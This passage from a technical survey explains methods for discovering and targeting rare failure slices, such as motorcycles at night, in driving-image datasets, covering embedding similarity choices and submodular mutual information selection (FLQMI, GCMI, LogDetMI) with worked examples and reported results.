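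When Domino used the tested classifier's own embeddings of photographs instead of CLIP's, the share of correct images among its top ten fell by nearly 15 percentage points. This is probably because training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes. A network trained to recognise motorcycles in any light, for example, may discard the information that distinguishes night from day.

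### Discovery on driving data

Domino uses one label and one prediction per image, but a street scene has dozens of objects. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead clusters a detector's individual mistakes. Each mistake gets two embeddings, one of the box and one of a region twice its size, because the surroundings often explain the error. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider crop showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. Developers can also create their own slices by selecting images or typing a description.

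Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tested another approach on BDD100K. Their method links each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, then looks for a group with both high loss (the model's error on each image) and many links inside the group. With $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for how far image $i$ belongs, $l_i$ for its loss and $q_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $j$ is a near neighbour of $i$, it solves

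$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $\alpha$ caps the slice's share of them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the links. For pedestrians, the method found a slice on which a YOLOv7 detector had an AP of 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. The images sampled from this slice all showed night scenes, as did those sampled from the traffic-light slice. Images chosen by high loss alone had no visible theme.

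This supports the method, which was not given time-of-day labels. The result gave developers little new information, however, because BDD100K already records the time of day. Capping slice size as a share of the dataset also favours broad conditions. If $\alpha$ is 5%, a slice can hold 1,000 of 20,000 images, so 20 images of motorcycles in fog would share it with 980 others.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

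Before developers can collect more data, someone has to decide what the images in a discovered slice have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs containing the same kind of object, such as a train, and asked where the model failed. Some groups came from Domino or a similar method called PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's mistakes. The researchers then tested the model on other images that fitted each answer, and counted the answer as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that object in general.

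| Source of the images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only Domino's lead over random mistakes was statistically significant. The three students who saw the same discovered slice all agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, the answer was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for discovered slices in general.

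Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms themselves mislead developers by picking out the failures within a group. A slice of 20 missed trains in snow seems to show that the model fails in snow, although it may recognise hundreds of other snowy trains. Developers can guard against this by testing the description on fresh images before spending a labelling budget on it. Matching images are hard to find for rare slices, and Johnson and colleagues had to leave out 44 of the 180 answers because they could not find 15 matching images for each.

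### Asking people which examples belong

People can also guide the search while it runs. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loop in which an algorithm picks an example and a person says whether it belongs to the slice. A small classifier learns from the answers and chooses the next example. This is a form of active learning, but the person already knows the correct label and judges only whether the example fits the pattern.

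All the experiments are on toxicity classification (recognising abusive online comments), and they use slice labels already in the dataset instead of a person's answers. For a slice of comments tagged "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 answers, 2% of the 12,504 available. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, took a few hundred answers to learn. A simpler classifier hardly improved on "disagree" and "sad" within the first 1,000 answers, probably because such comments share fewer words.

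Uncertainty sampling worked best here and discriminative active learning did worse, the reverse of Silcock and Löwe's result on hate speech. Their task was different because their classifier had to find groups missing from its first labels. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare slices, because a classifier that rejects every example still scores close to 100%. The study did not test the loop on images, where a person could probably answer such a question faster than they could draw boxes around everything in the scene.

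### Mining rare objects by concept

*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (Tsujimoto, 2025) reports the most direct test of text-based selection on driving data. It uses nuScenes, a public dataset of camera images and lidar, but uses the images only to choose scenes. It then trains CenterPoint, a 3D object detector, on those scenes.

An ordinary image detector cut objects out of more than 40,000 images. Two algorithms compared the objects' CLIP embeddings and kept about 10,000 unusual objects, and a vision-language model wrote a caption for each. Tsujimoto matched the captions against a list of concepts. About 1,000 objects matched the target concepts (bicycles and motorcycles), and about 6,000 were other uncommon objects. The training set combined a random 10% of the data with another 10% chosen for the target concepts or for rare objects in general. The table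 compares the resulting AP with the AP from training on a random 20%.

| Training data | Motorcycle | Bicycle | Construction vehicle | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 31.1 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 43.3 |
| Half random, half rare objects | 31.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 44.0 |
| Half random, half bicycles and motorcycles | 34.6 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 44.7 |
| Half random, half bicycles and construction vehicles | 32.7 | 11.9 | 8.5 | 44.7 |
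| All data | 55.3 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 56.3 |

Targeting motorcycles and bicycles raised the AP of each by more than three points, whereas choosing rare objects in general barely helped either. The motorcycle gain closes about a seventh of the gap between training on a random 20% of the data and training on all of it. A random fifth of the data gave 77% of the full dataset's mAP, only slightly less than the roughly 80% from a selected fifth, which Tsujimoto also presents as an advantage.

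When Tsujimoto targeted construction vehicles, results for that category were slightly worse than with random data. The category covers everything from excavators to cement mixers, and the captions often confused them with trucks. The captioning model must therefore be able to recognise the target concept.

Tsujimoto did not compare the method with active learning, so the results do not show whether selecting by concept works better than uncertainty sampling. The scores are also for whole classes, and the extra motorcycles may mostly have been daytime ones. An image detector does the initial selection, so a motorcycle it misses in the dark never gets a caption.

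## How similarity between driving images is computed

To find more images like a few examples, a program measures how similar two images are by comparing their embeddings, which a neural network computes. An image of a motorcycle at night may be scored as similar to images of other motorcycles, to other night scenes, or to neither, depending on the network and which part of the image it embeds.

### Cosine similarity

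The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. In *TALISMAN*, Kothawade and colleagues first divide every embedding by its length, a step known as L2 normalisation. The dot product of two normalised embeddings is their cosine similarity, and graphics processors can compute huge numbers of dot products at once. Normalisation discards length, so an embedding and the same embedding multiplied by two count as identical.

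The program stores the similarity scores in a matrix $S$, where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$. With five query images and a pool of 100,000, the matrix has five rows and 100,000 columns. The program later selects a batch using submodular mutual information (SMI) for relevance and submodular conditional gain (SCG) for novelty. Both are computed from such matrices, so they cannot account for anything missing from the embeddings.

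### Which network and which layer

Methods commonly compare images using features from the network's penultimate layer, the last one before it computes class scores. Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) use this layer for image classification in *Active Data Discovery*. Their method, ADD, searches for classes and slices that are entirely missing from the labelled set. For detection, both ADD and *TALISMAN* use the features the detector pools from each region.

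The detector's own features are weak at first, and Kothawade and colleagues attribute *TALISMAN*'s larger gains in later rounds to better embeddings. Engineers also have to embed the whole pool again in each round, because retraining the detector changes its features.

Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *SIMILAR*, instead compare last-layer gradients computed with guessed labels, as in BADGE. Each gradient is the embedding $z$ multiplied by an error vector $e$ (the predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the guessed class), so the cosine similarity of two gradients splits into two factors:

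$$\cos(g_x,g_y)=\cos(e_x,e_y)\,\cos(z_x,z_y)$$

Two images get a high similarity score if their embeddings are similar and training on them would correct the class scores in the same direction. The score can therefore separate images that look alike but would change the network in different ways during training.

It can also separate images that belong together. With only two classes, motorcycle and background, $e$ can point in only two opposite directions, one for each guess. Suppose a recognised motorcycle and a missed one have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The guessed labels are "motorcycle" for the first and "background" for the second, so their gradient similarity is −0.9, and a search for images like the recognised motorcycle would rank the missed one near the bottom. With more classes, the first factor can also take values between −1 and 1. The guess is always wrong for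 a class missing from the labelled set, the objection Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues raise against guessed labels in ADD.

Cosine similarity also discards the gradient's length, which BADGE relies on to favour uncertain examples. *SIMILAR* defines similarity as a plain dot product, which would keep the length, but its experiments use the cosine.

Features from a separate pretrained network, such as CLIP, do not depend on the detector's small labelled set. They stay fixed, so engineers can embed the pool once and reuse the result, but the features may not reflect the distinctions the detector gets wrong. The separate network can also be a driving model. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a driving challenge, describes choosing video clips with embeddings from SparseDrive. An encoder combines the objects and map elements in each frame, then models how they change over time to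 produce one embedding per clip. The team used distances between these embeddings to find clips that differed from the training data or resembled scenarios in which its model had failed.

### Whole images and regions

Networks such as ResNet-50 produce a whole-image embedding by averaging features over a grid of positions. In a simplified example, a motorcycle fills one of 100 grid cells, the other 99 show road, and the embeddings of road and motorcycle are at right angles and equally long. The cosine similarity between the image's average and the motorcycle's embedding is then about 0.01, while an embedding of just that cell would score 1. Fog or darkness changes nearly all 100 cells, so it also changes the average.

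Besides clutter, the share of the image that an object fills also affects its embedding. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) pasted the same picture of an object, without resizing it, onto larger and larger grey canvases. When the object's share of the image fell to 1/36, its embedding had a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with that of the tightly framed version. In a related test with 3,021 computer-generated objects, all twelve pretrained networks got worse at matching an object to itself when it filled different shares of the two images. For nine of the networks, cropping both images to the object removed at least 80% of the failures. Searches also worked better when the object was larger in the query than in the image being searched, so developers who use whole street scenes as queries would probably get better results by cropping them first.

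In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of embedding on driving images. They had people annotate 90 rare classes in 423,798 images from eleven datasets, then measured how well networks ranked the test images for each class. The table compares RADIO, which here gives one embedding per image, with a variant that keeps one embedding for each of 4,096 patches and ranks images by their best-matching patch. The scores are mean average precision, computed over ranked images instead of bounding boxes.

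| Query | Embedding | Scenes | Small loose objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Whole image | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Text | Patches | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Five example images | Whole image | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Five example images | Patches | 10.4% | 7.6% |

Using patches doubled the score on small objects such as balls and traffic cones, whether the query was text or a set of images. Whole-image embeddings were clearly better for scenes, but only with text queries. The scene category is a loose test of weather because it includes open car doors and flashing lights as well as fog and snow. The patch variant also mistook a dirty windscreen for fog, which shows the risk of focusing on small regions.

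Developers can use both the whole image and regions within it. When Embacher and colleagues added region proposals to the whole image for another network, BLIP2, its score with image queries rose from 7.95% to 12.46%. They used a detector's raw proposals because its final output treats unfamiliar objects as background and leaves them out.

A fixed grid needs no detector. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (Choi, Lim et al., 2025) cuts each image into grids of increasing fineness, embeds every piece and keeps the best match. On a test of finding particular objects in photographs, this raised CLIP's mAP from 31.6% to 53.4%. The whole image plus 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids requires storing 14 embeddings per image instead of one, still far fewer than 300 proposals would need. Because the grid covers the whole image, it cannot miss a motorcycle as a proposal network can, but it may split one between pieces.

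### Reducing many region scores to one

If a labelled image has $T$ boxed objects and a pool image has $P$ proposals, comparing their regions gives a $T \times P$ table of cosine similarities $x_{tp}$, but the selection rule uses a single number for each pair of images.

*TALISMAN* takes the largest entry:

$$S=\max_{t,p}\,x_{tp}$$

Taking the maximum over proposals is meant to capture whether the pool image contains anything like one of the queried objects, whatever else is in the picture. Suppose a queried motorcycle scores 0.35, 0.80 and 0.20 against three proposals. The maximum is 0.80 and the mean is 0.45. With 300 proposals, one at 0.80 and the rest at 0.20, the maximum is unchanged but the mean falls to 0.202. An image with no motorcycle, in which every proposal scores 0.25, would then rank higher by the mean. The drawback of the maximum is that a single accidental match among the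 300 can determine the score.

ADD also uses the maximum for query images. For images of known objects, which new selections should differ from, it finds the best proposal for each labelled box and then takes the worst of these matches:

$$S=\min_t\,\max_p\,x_{tp}$$

A low value means that some object in the *labelled* image has no counterpart in the pool image. Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues intend it to indicate something slightly different, that the pool image may contain something unknown. If the labelled image shows a car and a bus, a pool image with only a car scores low, although nothing in it is new. A pool image with a car, a bus and an unknown animal still scores high, because an extra proposal can never lower a maximum.

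Beck, Kothawade and colleagues (2023), in *STREAMLINE*, average in both directions:

$$S=\frac12\left(\frac1T\sum_t\max_p x_{tp}+\frac1P\sum_p\max_t x_{tp}\right)$$

The first term measures how well the second image's objects cover those of the first, and the second measures the reverse. The score is meant to compare the full contents of the two images. The table below applies each rule to the example above, then adds a second labelled object that scores 0.30, 0.25 and 0.50 against the same proposals.

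| Rule | One labelled object | Two labelled objects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Minimum of the maxima | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average of two coverage averages | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Plain mean | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Averaging coverage works well for finding images that repeat what is already labelled, since two frames of the same street will match object for object. It is weak at finding one rare object in a busy scene. If 20 objects in a pool image match at 0.9, a motorcycle matches at only 0.3, and every object in the labelled image still has a match at 0.9, the score falls only from 0.90 to about 0.89.

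A similar choice arises when the query set has several images, where the maximum may do worse. In Embacher and colleagues' tests of BLIP2, averaging the five query embeddings before the search gave 7.95%, while ranking by the closest single query gave 5.73%. They suggest that incidental features of one example affect the average less.

### Different features for the slice and the images

STREAMLINE assumes that a fleet's images arrive in batches, each from one condition such as fog. It uses two networks because it must first identify the labelled slice that a batch most resembles, and then choose images from the batch that differ from those already labelled in that slice.

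Beck and colleagues identify the slice using features from PSPNet, a pretrained scene-segmentation network that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or sky. These features describe the scene as a whole, so they suit scene-wide conditions such as fog, rain and darkness. A detector's object features are less suitable because training may have removed information about such conditions.

To choose images, Beck and colleagues switch from PSPNet's scene features to the object features of the detector they are training, because object-to-object similarity matters more for detection. Two foggy streets with the same layout could have nearly identical PSPNet features even if only one has a cyclist in it.

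STREAMLINE identified the slice correctly in every round on all three driving datasets. These were easy cases: each dataset had two slices, each batch came from a single slice, and two of the three datasets used computer-generated rain and fog. On satellite images, where STREAMLINE used the classifier's own features for both tasks, it sometimes chose the wrong slice. The test that removed one component at a time used only satellite images, so it does not show how much PSPNet contributed on driving images.

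### What the matrix costs

Comparing $n$ pool images with $q$ query images produces $n \times q$ scores. For 100,000 images and five queries, that is 500,000 scores, or 2 MB at four bytes each. The program computes each score from up to 300 region comparisons per query object and can then discard the comparisons.

A search index can make such comparisons even faster. In Embacher and colleagues' tests, an index cut BLIP2's search time over the test set from 5.55 to 0.28 seconds and lowered mean average precision by only 0.4%. An index saves the most time with a fixed network, because retraining a detector makes the stored embeddings out of date.

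Some selection rules, including those that measure how well a batch represents the whole pool, need the similarity between every pair of pool images. For a pool of $n$ images, that takes $n^2$ scores, so 100,000 images need 10 billion scores, which take up 40 GB. Doubling the pool quadruples the number of scores, but would only double it if each pool image were compared with just the queries.

The standard remedy, which *SIMILAR* describes, is to split the pool at random into $p$ partitions and choose $B/p$ images from each, where $B$ is the labelling budget. Each partition needs $(n/p)^2$ scores, so the total is $n^2/p$. With 50 partitions, the total falls from 10 billion scores to 200 million, and a program that handles one partition at a time holds only 4 million (16 MB) in memory. If engineers add partitions as the pool grows so that each stays the same size, the total number of scores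 rises only in proportion to $n$.

When the pool is partitioned, images in different partitions are never compared. Two nearly identical frames have about a 2% chance of landing in the same one of 50 partitions, so in most cases the program could choose both without detecting the duplication. Equal quotas can also miss images from rare slices. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show motorcycles at night and the budget is 100, so each of the 50 partitions supplies two. By chance, about seven partitions will contain none of these images and others will contain three or more. Even a perfect similarity score would then find only about 73 of the 100, compared with all of them in an undivided pool.

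In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues selected 25,000 images at a time from about 664,000. One selection rule needed only comparisons with the query set, so it could run without partitioning. It beat two rules that ran on 50 partitions. The researchers plausibly attribute its lead to the lack of partitioning, but the rules also score batches differently, and they ran the experiment only once.

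## Choosing images that resemble known failures

A similarity matrix records how closely each image in the unlabelled pool matches each query image. Labelling the closest matches is the simplest way to use it, but this can select many nearly identical images. If a test car waited at a red light behind a motorcycle, for example, the 60 closest matches may be 60 frames of that motorcycle. Many selection methods therefore score the whole batch together with a submodular function, in which each added image raises the score by less as the batch grows.

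### Submodular functions and the greedy algorithm

Let $f(A)$ be the score of a set of images $A$. The function $f$ is submodular if, for every larger set $A'$ that contains all of $A$ and every image $x$ outside $A'$,

$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(A'\cup\{x\})-f(A')$$

Suppose $f$ counts the different conditions that a set of images shows. Adding an image of a motorcycle at night raises $f$ by two if the set is empty, by one if the set already shows night but no motorcycle, and by zero if it already shows both night and a motorcycle.

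Finding the best batch exactly would take far too long, because there are about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> ways to choose even ten images from 100,000. The greedy algorithm builds the batch one image at a time instead. It works out how much each remaining image would add to the score, takes the one that adds most, and repeats until the batch reaches the labelling budget $B$.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that this shortcut has a limited cost. If $f$ is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when an image is added, the greedy batch $A_g$ and the best possible batch $A^*$ satisfy

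$$f(A_g)\ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac1e\right) f(A^*)\ \approx\ 0.63\,f(A^*)$$

The proof bounds how much of the gap to $f(A^*)$ remains after each step. At any step, adding all $B$ images of the best batch would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those images separately sum to at least the gap, so at least one image would close at least $1/B$ of it. The greedy algorithm picks an image at least that good, so after $B$ steps at most $(1-1/B)^B$ of the original gap is left, which is always less than $1/e$, or about 37%.

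The guarantee covers only the score, not the detector's safety. A batch with 63% of the best possible score need not contain 63% of the motorcycles in the best batch, or produce 63% of the possible improvement in AP. If the embedding places motorcycles at night next to wet tarmac, the highest-scoring batch may be full of images of wet tarmac, and even an algorithm that found this batch exactly would leave the detector as dangerous as before.

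Speeding up the search can also make it miss rare slices at some steps. The running times in *SIMILAR* mostly assume stochastic greedy, which examines only a random sample of the pool at each step and lowers the guarantee by a small amount $\epsilon$. With 100,000 images, a budget of 200 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, each sample holds about 2,300 images, so the search takes about 460,000 evaluations instead of 20 million. But if only 100 images in the pool show motorcycles at night, about one sample in ten contains none of them, and the algorithm has to add a different kind of image at that step.

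### Submodular mutual information

To find images like the query set $Q$, the score has to reward only what the batch has in common with it. Information theory has a measure of this kind. Entropy, $H$, measures the uncertainty in a set of random variables, and the mutual information of two sets is $H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$. Entropy is itself submodular, and submodular mutual information (SMI) replaces it with any submodular function:

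$$I_f(A;Q)=f(A)+f(Q)-f(A\cup Q)$$

*Submodular Combinatorial Information Measures with Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) studies the general measure and traces special cases of it back to 1983, including one used in batch active learning in 2011.

Suppose $f$ counts the distinct conditions in a set of images. The query image $Q$ shows a motorcycle, night and a wet road, and the batch $A$ so far contains one image of a motorcycle at night on a bridge. Then $f(A)$ and $f(Q)$ are both 3 and $f(A\cup Q)$ is 4, so the SMI is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, the number of conditions they share. The bridge doesn't affect the SMI because it adds one to both $f(A)$ and $f(A\cup Q)$. Adding a second image of a motorcycle at night to the batch would leave the SMI unchanged, but adding one with a wet road would raise it to 3.

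The method then selects the batch of at most $B$ pool images with the highest $I_f(A;Q)$. Kothawade, Kaushal and colleagues (2021) warn in *PRISM*, the source of several formulas used since, that SMI is not always submodular in $A$ even when $f$ is, so the 63% guarantee has to be checked for each version of the score. It holds for the two versions tested most on driving images if no similarity is negative. Cosine similarities can be negative, although the greedy algorithm would rarely select an image with negative similarities.

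### Three scores and a choice of two images

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing depots close to customers. It scores a set by how similar each image in the data is to its nearest representative in the set. The version of SMI that Kothawade and colleagues derive from it in *PRISM* is FLQMI, which *TALISMAN* calls FLMI:

$$I(A;Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{x\in A}S_{qx}+\eta\sum_{x\in A}\max_{q\in Q}S_{qx}$$

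Here $S_{qx}$ is the similarity between query image $q$ and chosen image $x$.

The sum over $Q$ measures coverage, or how close each query is to its nearest chosen image. The sum over $A$ measures relevance, or how close each chosen image is to its nearest query. The weight $\eta$, usually 1, sets how much relevance counts.

Graph cut rewards images that resemble many others in the data $V$ and subtracts the similarity within the set:

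$$f(A)=\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in V}S_{ij}-\lambda\sum_{i,j\in A}S_{ij}$$

Putting this into the definition of SMI cancels nearly everything, including the penalty for similar images within the batch. Only the similarities between batch and query set are left:

$$I(A;Q)=2\lambda\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in Q}S_{ij}$$

This is GCMI, which ranks images by their total similarity to the queries and takes the top $B$, as an ordinary search would. The greedy algorithm always finds the highest-scoring batch, so any duplicates in it come from the score.

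Suppose there are two query images and three candidates. Image $a$ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the queries, its near-duplicate $b$ has 0.85 and 0.3, and $c$ has 0.2 and 0.8. With $\lambda$ and $\eta$ both 1, the possible pairs score as follows.

| Pair | GCMI | FLQMI: coverage | FLQMI: relevance | FLQMI: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | **4.70** | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.95 |
| a and c | 4.40 | 1.70 | 1.70 | **3.40** |
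| b and c | 4.30 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.30 |

GCMI picks the near-duplicates, $a$ and $b$. FLQMI also picks $a$ first, which scores 2.1 alone, but then picks $c$. Adding $b$ would raise the score by 0.85, all from relevance, while adding $c$ raises it by 1.3 because $c$ also covers the second query. With $\eta$ above 10, relevance would outweigh coverage, and FLQMI would pick $a$ and $b$, as GCMI does.

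FLQMI's protection against duplicates weakens quickly as the batch grows, because it never compares pool images with each other. Once the batch holds $a$ and $c$, both queries have a good match. Image $b$ would still gain 0.85, while a motorcycle in a new scene, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.79 to the queries, would gain 0.79. With five queries, the coverage sum cannot exceed 5, but the relevance sum over 200 images can approach 200. FLQMI therefore selects most of a large batch by similarity to the nearest query.

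The log-determinant form, LogDetMI, does compare pool images with each other:

$$I(A;Q)=\log\det S_A-\log\det\!\left(S_A-S_{A,Q}\,S_Q^{-1}\,S_{A,Q}^{\top}\right)$$

$S_A$ and $S_Q$ contain the similarities within the batch and within the query set, and $S_{A,Q}$ contains those between the two. Suppose two images each have a similarity of 0.9 to a single query. Either image alone scores 1.66. The second adds only 0.02 if their similarity to each other is 0.99, but 1.40 if it is 0.7. Unlike FLQMI and GCMI, this function requires the similarity matrix for all pairs of pool images.

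### TALISMAN on driving images

*TALISMAN* applies FLQMI and GCMI to object detection. The engineers supply a few query images of the slice, with boxes around the objects that matter, and run the usual labelling loop. In each round, a program computes the similarity matrix from the best match between a boxed query object and a region proposal, and the greedy algorithm selects the batch. The query set does not change between rounds.

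Kothawade and colleagues tested the method on five slices of BDD100K, using Faster R-CNN and averaging the results over five runs. They made the first labelled set imbalanced, with ten objects of the class outside the slice for every one inside it. For example, the set for motorcycles at night had ten motorcycles from other times of day for each one at night. The paper's supplement gives the sizes of these initial sets.

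| Slice | Labelled images at the start | Query images |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles at night | 363 | 5 |
| Bicycles at night | 348 | 5 |
| Pedestrians at night | 355 | 3 |
| Pedestrians in rain | 361 | 5 |
| Pedestrians on a highway | 362 | 5 |

Selecting images by SMI score gave about 5 to 14 points more AP on the rare slices, and about 2 to 3 points more mAP, than the other selection rules did with the same labelling budget. The detectors in that comparison had also been trained on newly labelled images, so the improvement over the starting detector was larger. BDD100K's detection labels cover ten classes, so a gain of 14 points in one class would raise mAP by only 1.4 points. Other classes probably improved as well. Images chosen for a motorcycle also contain cars, signs and pedestrians, which people label at the same time.

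The slices also differ in how much the condition affects the image inside the pedestrian's box. Darkness and rain change the pedestrian's appearance, so region features can plausibly reflect them. A highway is mostly outside the box, and a pedestrian on a highway may look much like one on a pavement. To find highway cases, the search can use only the edges of the box and whatever context the detector's features carry from beyond it.

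Most of the competing rules, such as entropy, margin and random choice, did not use any information about the target slice, so beating them mainly shows that specifying a target helps. Targeted entropy was a fairer comparison because it also used the query images, and both SMI scores beat it too. It may do worse because the version in *PRISM* multiplies an example's uncertainty by its similarity to the target. If the detector gives a motorcycle a probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and with a similarity of 0.8 to the query the motorcycle scores 0.06. A car with the maximum entropy of 1 bit and a similarity of only 0.2 scores 0.20 and ranks higher. SMI does not use confidence, so it can still select a motorcycle that the detector classifies as background, provided that a region proposal covers it.

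In a separate test, the researchers treated motorcycles at any hour as a rare class. The SMI scores led by 8 to 14 points of AP on motorcycles and by 3 to 4 points of mAP. Motorcycle AP still ended no higher than about 25%, after the labelled set had grown to roughly 1,600 images. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the rare classes were boats and bottles, and the SMI scores led by 8 to 10 points of AP, averaged over the two classes.

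All these results come from detectors at the very start of training. A fleet operator with millions of labelled images may already have thousands showing motorcycles at night, and a few hundred more would probably help much less. The supplement includes pictures of motorcycles that the detector missed before retraining and found afterward, but these are hand-picked examples and don't show how often retraining fixed such misses.

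### Rare classes in SIMILAR and PRISM

In *SIMILAR*, Kothawade and colleagues had tested the same scores on image classification, where each image has a single label. They made half of the classes rare in CIFAR-10 (small photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet. On the first two, they started with 125 labelled images, added 125 per round from a pool of about 16,500, and used a query set of 25 images from the five rare classes. Common images outnumbered rare ones by 20 to 1 on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives the ratio as 10 to 1 in the main text and 20 to 1 in the appendix. On ImageNet, with 500 rare classes, the ratio was 5 to 1 and the query set held 2,500 images.

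Kothawade and colleagues report that the SMI scores beat uncertainty sampling, BADGE and core-set selection by about 10 to 18 percentage points of accuracy on the rare classes and by 5 to 10 points overall. The other methods selected too few rare images. FLQMI and LogDetMI did better than GCMI, which did poorly on MNIST. Adding a separate bonus for variety to GCMI consistently worsened the results, perhaps because the bonus tends to favour images unlike the queries.

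One comparison suggests that a batch's value depends on variety as well as the number of rare images it contains. A method based on the Fisher kernel, which compares training images with a validation set, matched the SMI scores only when it had 1,000 validation images instead of 25. With the larger set, it selected many more rare images on MNIST than FLQMI and LogDetMI did, but accuracy was no higher.

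On MNIST, with a 100-to-1 imbalance and 25 images per round, LogDetMI clearly performed best, followed by FLQMI and the Fisher method. The researchers ran each CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiment three times.

In a smaller experiment on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the rare class, query images that the classifier had got wrong led to larger gains than other pneumonia images. The query set had five images, and the classifier selected ten per round. The result supports building query sets from observed failures, although a missed motorcycle is useful as a query only if its embedding resembles those of other missed motorcycles.

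*PRISM* tested a single round of selection on four image datasets, using ten query images and an imbalance of 20 to 1, and averaged the results over ten runs. Selecting images with SMI scores raised accuracy on the target classes by about 20 to 30 points, roughly 12 points more than other methods did. To reach the same accuracy on those classes, random choice needed 20 to 50 times as many labels as the SMI scores, and the best competing method needed two to four times as many. Here too, FLQMI and LogDetMI beat GCMI. Kothawade and colleagues recommend FLQMI because it is also fast on large pools.

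### Why GCMI did best on motorcycles at night

In *TALISMAN*, the order was reversed for motorcycles at night, where GCMI did best. GCMI is effectively a ranked search, so this result supports searching with region embeddings more than it supports using diminishing returns.

Beck, Pham and Iyer (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Submodular Information Measures for Targeted Data Subset Selection*, offer a partial explanation. They define relevance as the number of wanted images in a batch, and coverage as the average similarity between each query and its best match in the batch. They drew random batches of five points from artificial clusters and measured how closely each SMI score's ranking of the batches matched the ranking by relevance or by coverage, with 1 for perfect agreement. The table includes FLVMI, a facility-location score that compares the batch with the whole pool. Its coverage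 figures are for wanted images left in the pool, not for the queries.

| Score | Relevance, one wanted cluster | Coverage, one wanted cluster | Relevance, two wanted clusters | Coverage, two wanted clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCMI | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| FLQMI | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| FLVMI | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

When the wanted images form one cluster, GCMI and FLQMI are almost equal. When they form two, GCMI becomes a much poorer measure of coverage, because a batch drawn entirely from one cluster can still score highly. Images of motorcycles at night may behave like one cluster, but *SIMILAR* searched for five rare classes at once on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. GCMI there adds up the similarity to all 25 queries, so it gives higher scores to images from whichever rare class also resembles the other four.

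The same could happen inside a slice. For example, four of the five query images might show motorcycles with riders and one a parked motorcycle. If similarity is 0.8 within each type and 0.4 across types, the similarities to the query images add up to 3.6 for a new image with a rider and 2.4 for a new image of a parked motorcycle. GCMI would select parked motorcycles only after it ran out of images with riders. FLQMI's relevance sum gives both types 0.8. A rise in AP for the whole slice could hide continued failures on parked motorcycles.

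The number of targets cannot explain all of these results, however. On PASCAL VOC, both SMI scores selected boats and bottles when the query set contained both classes. Pneumonia was the only target class in one of the four datasets in *PRISM*, but Kothawade and colleagues do not report that dataset as an exception to GCMI's lower ranking.

Noise in the similarities may also matter. A street scene has hundreds of region proposals, any of which can match one query by accident, and FLQMI gives full credit for a match with a single query. GCMI averages over all five queries, so one accidental match counts for less. Embacher and colleagues' search tests on driving images fit this explanation, since averaging five query embeddings worked better than ranking by the closest one. Images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST show one centred object, so accidental matches are less likely. None of the experiments varied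 the number of targets and the amount of clutter separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

Beck and colleagues also prove limits on how many wanted images a batch can contain, given its score. For GCMI, let $m$ be the sum of each chosen image's average similarity to the queries. If no unwanted image has an average similarity above $\Delta_1$, and no wanted image has one above $\Delta_2$, the number of wanted images $\chi$ in a batch of $B$ satisfies

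$$\chi\ \ge\ \frac{m-B\,\Delta_1}{\Delta_2-\Delta_1}$$

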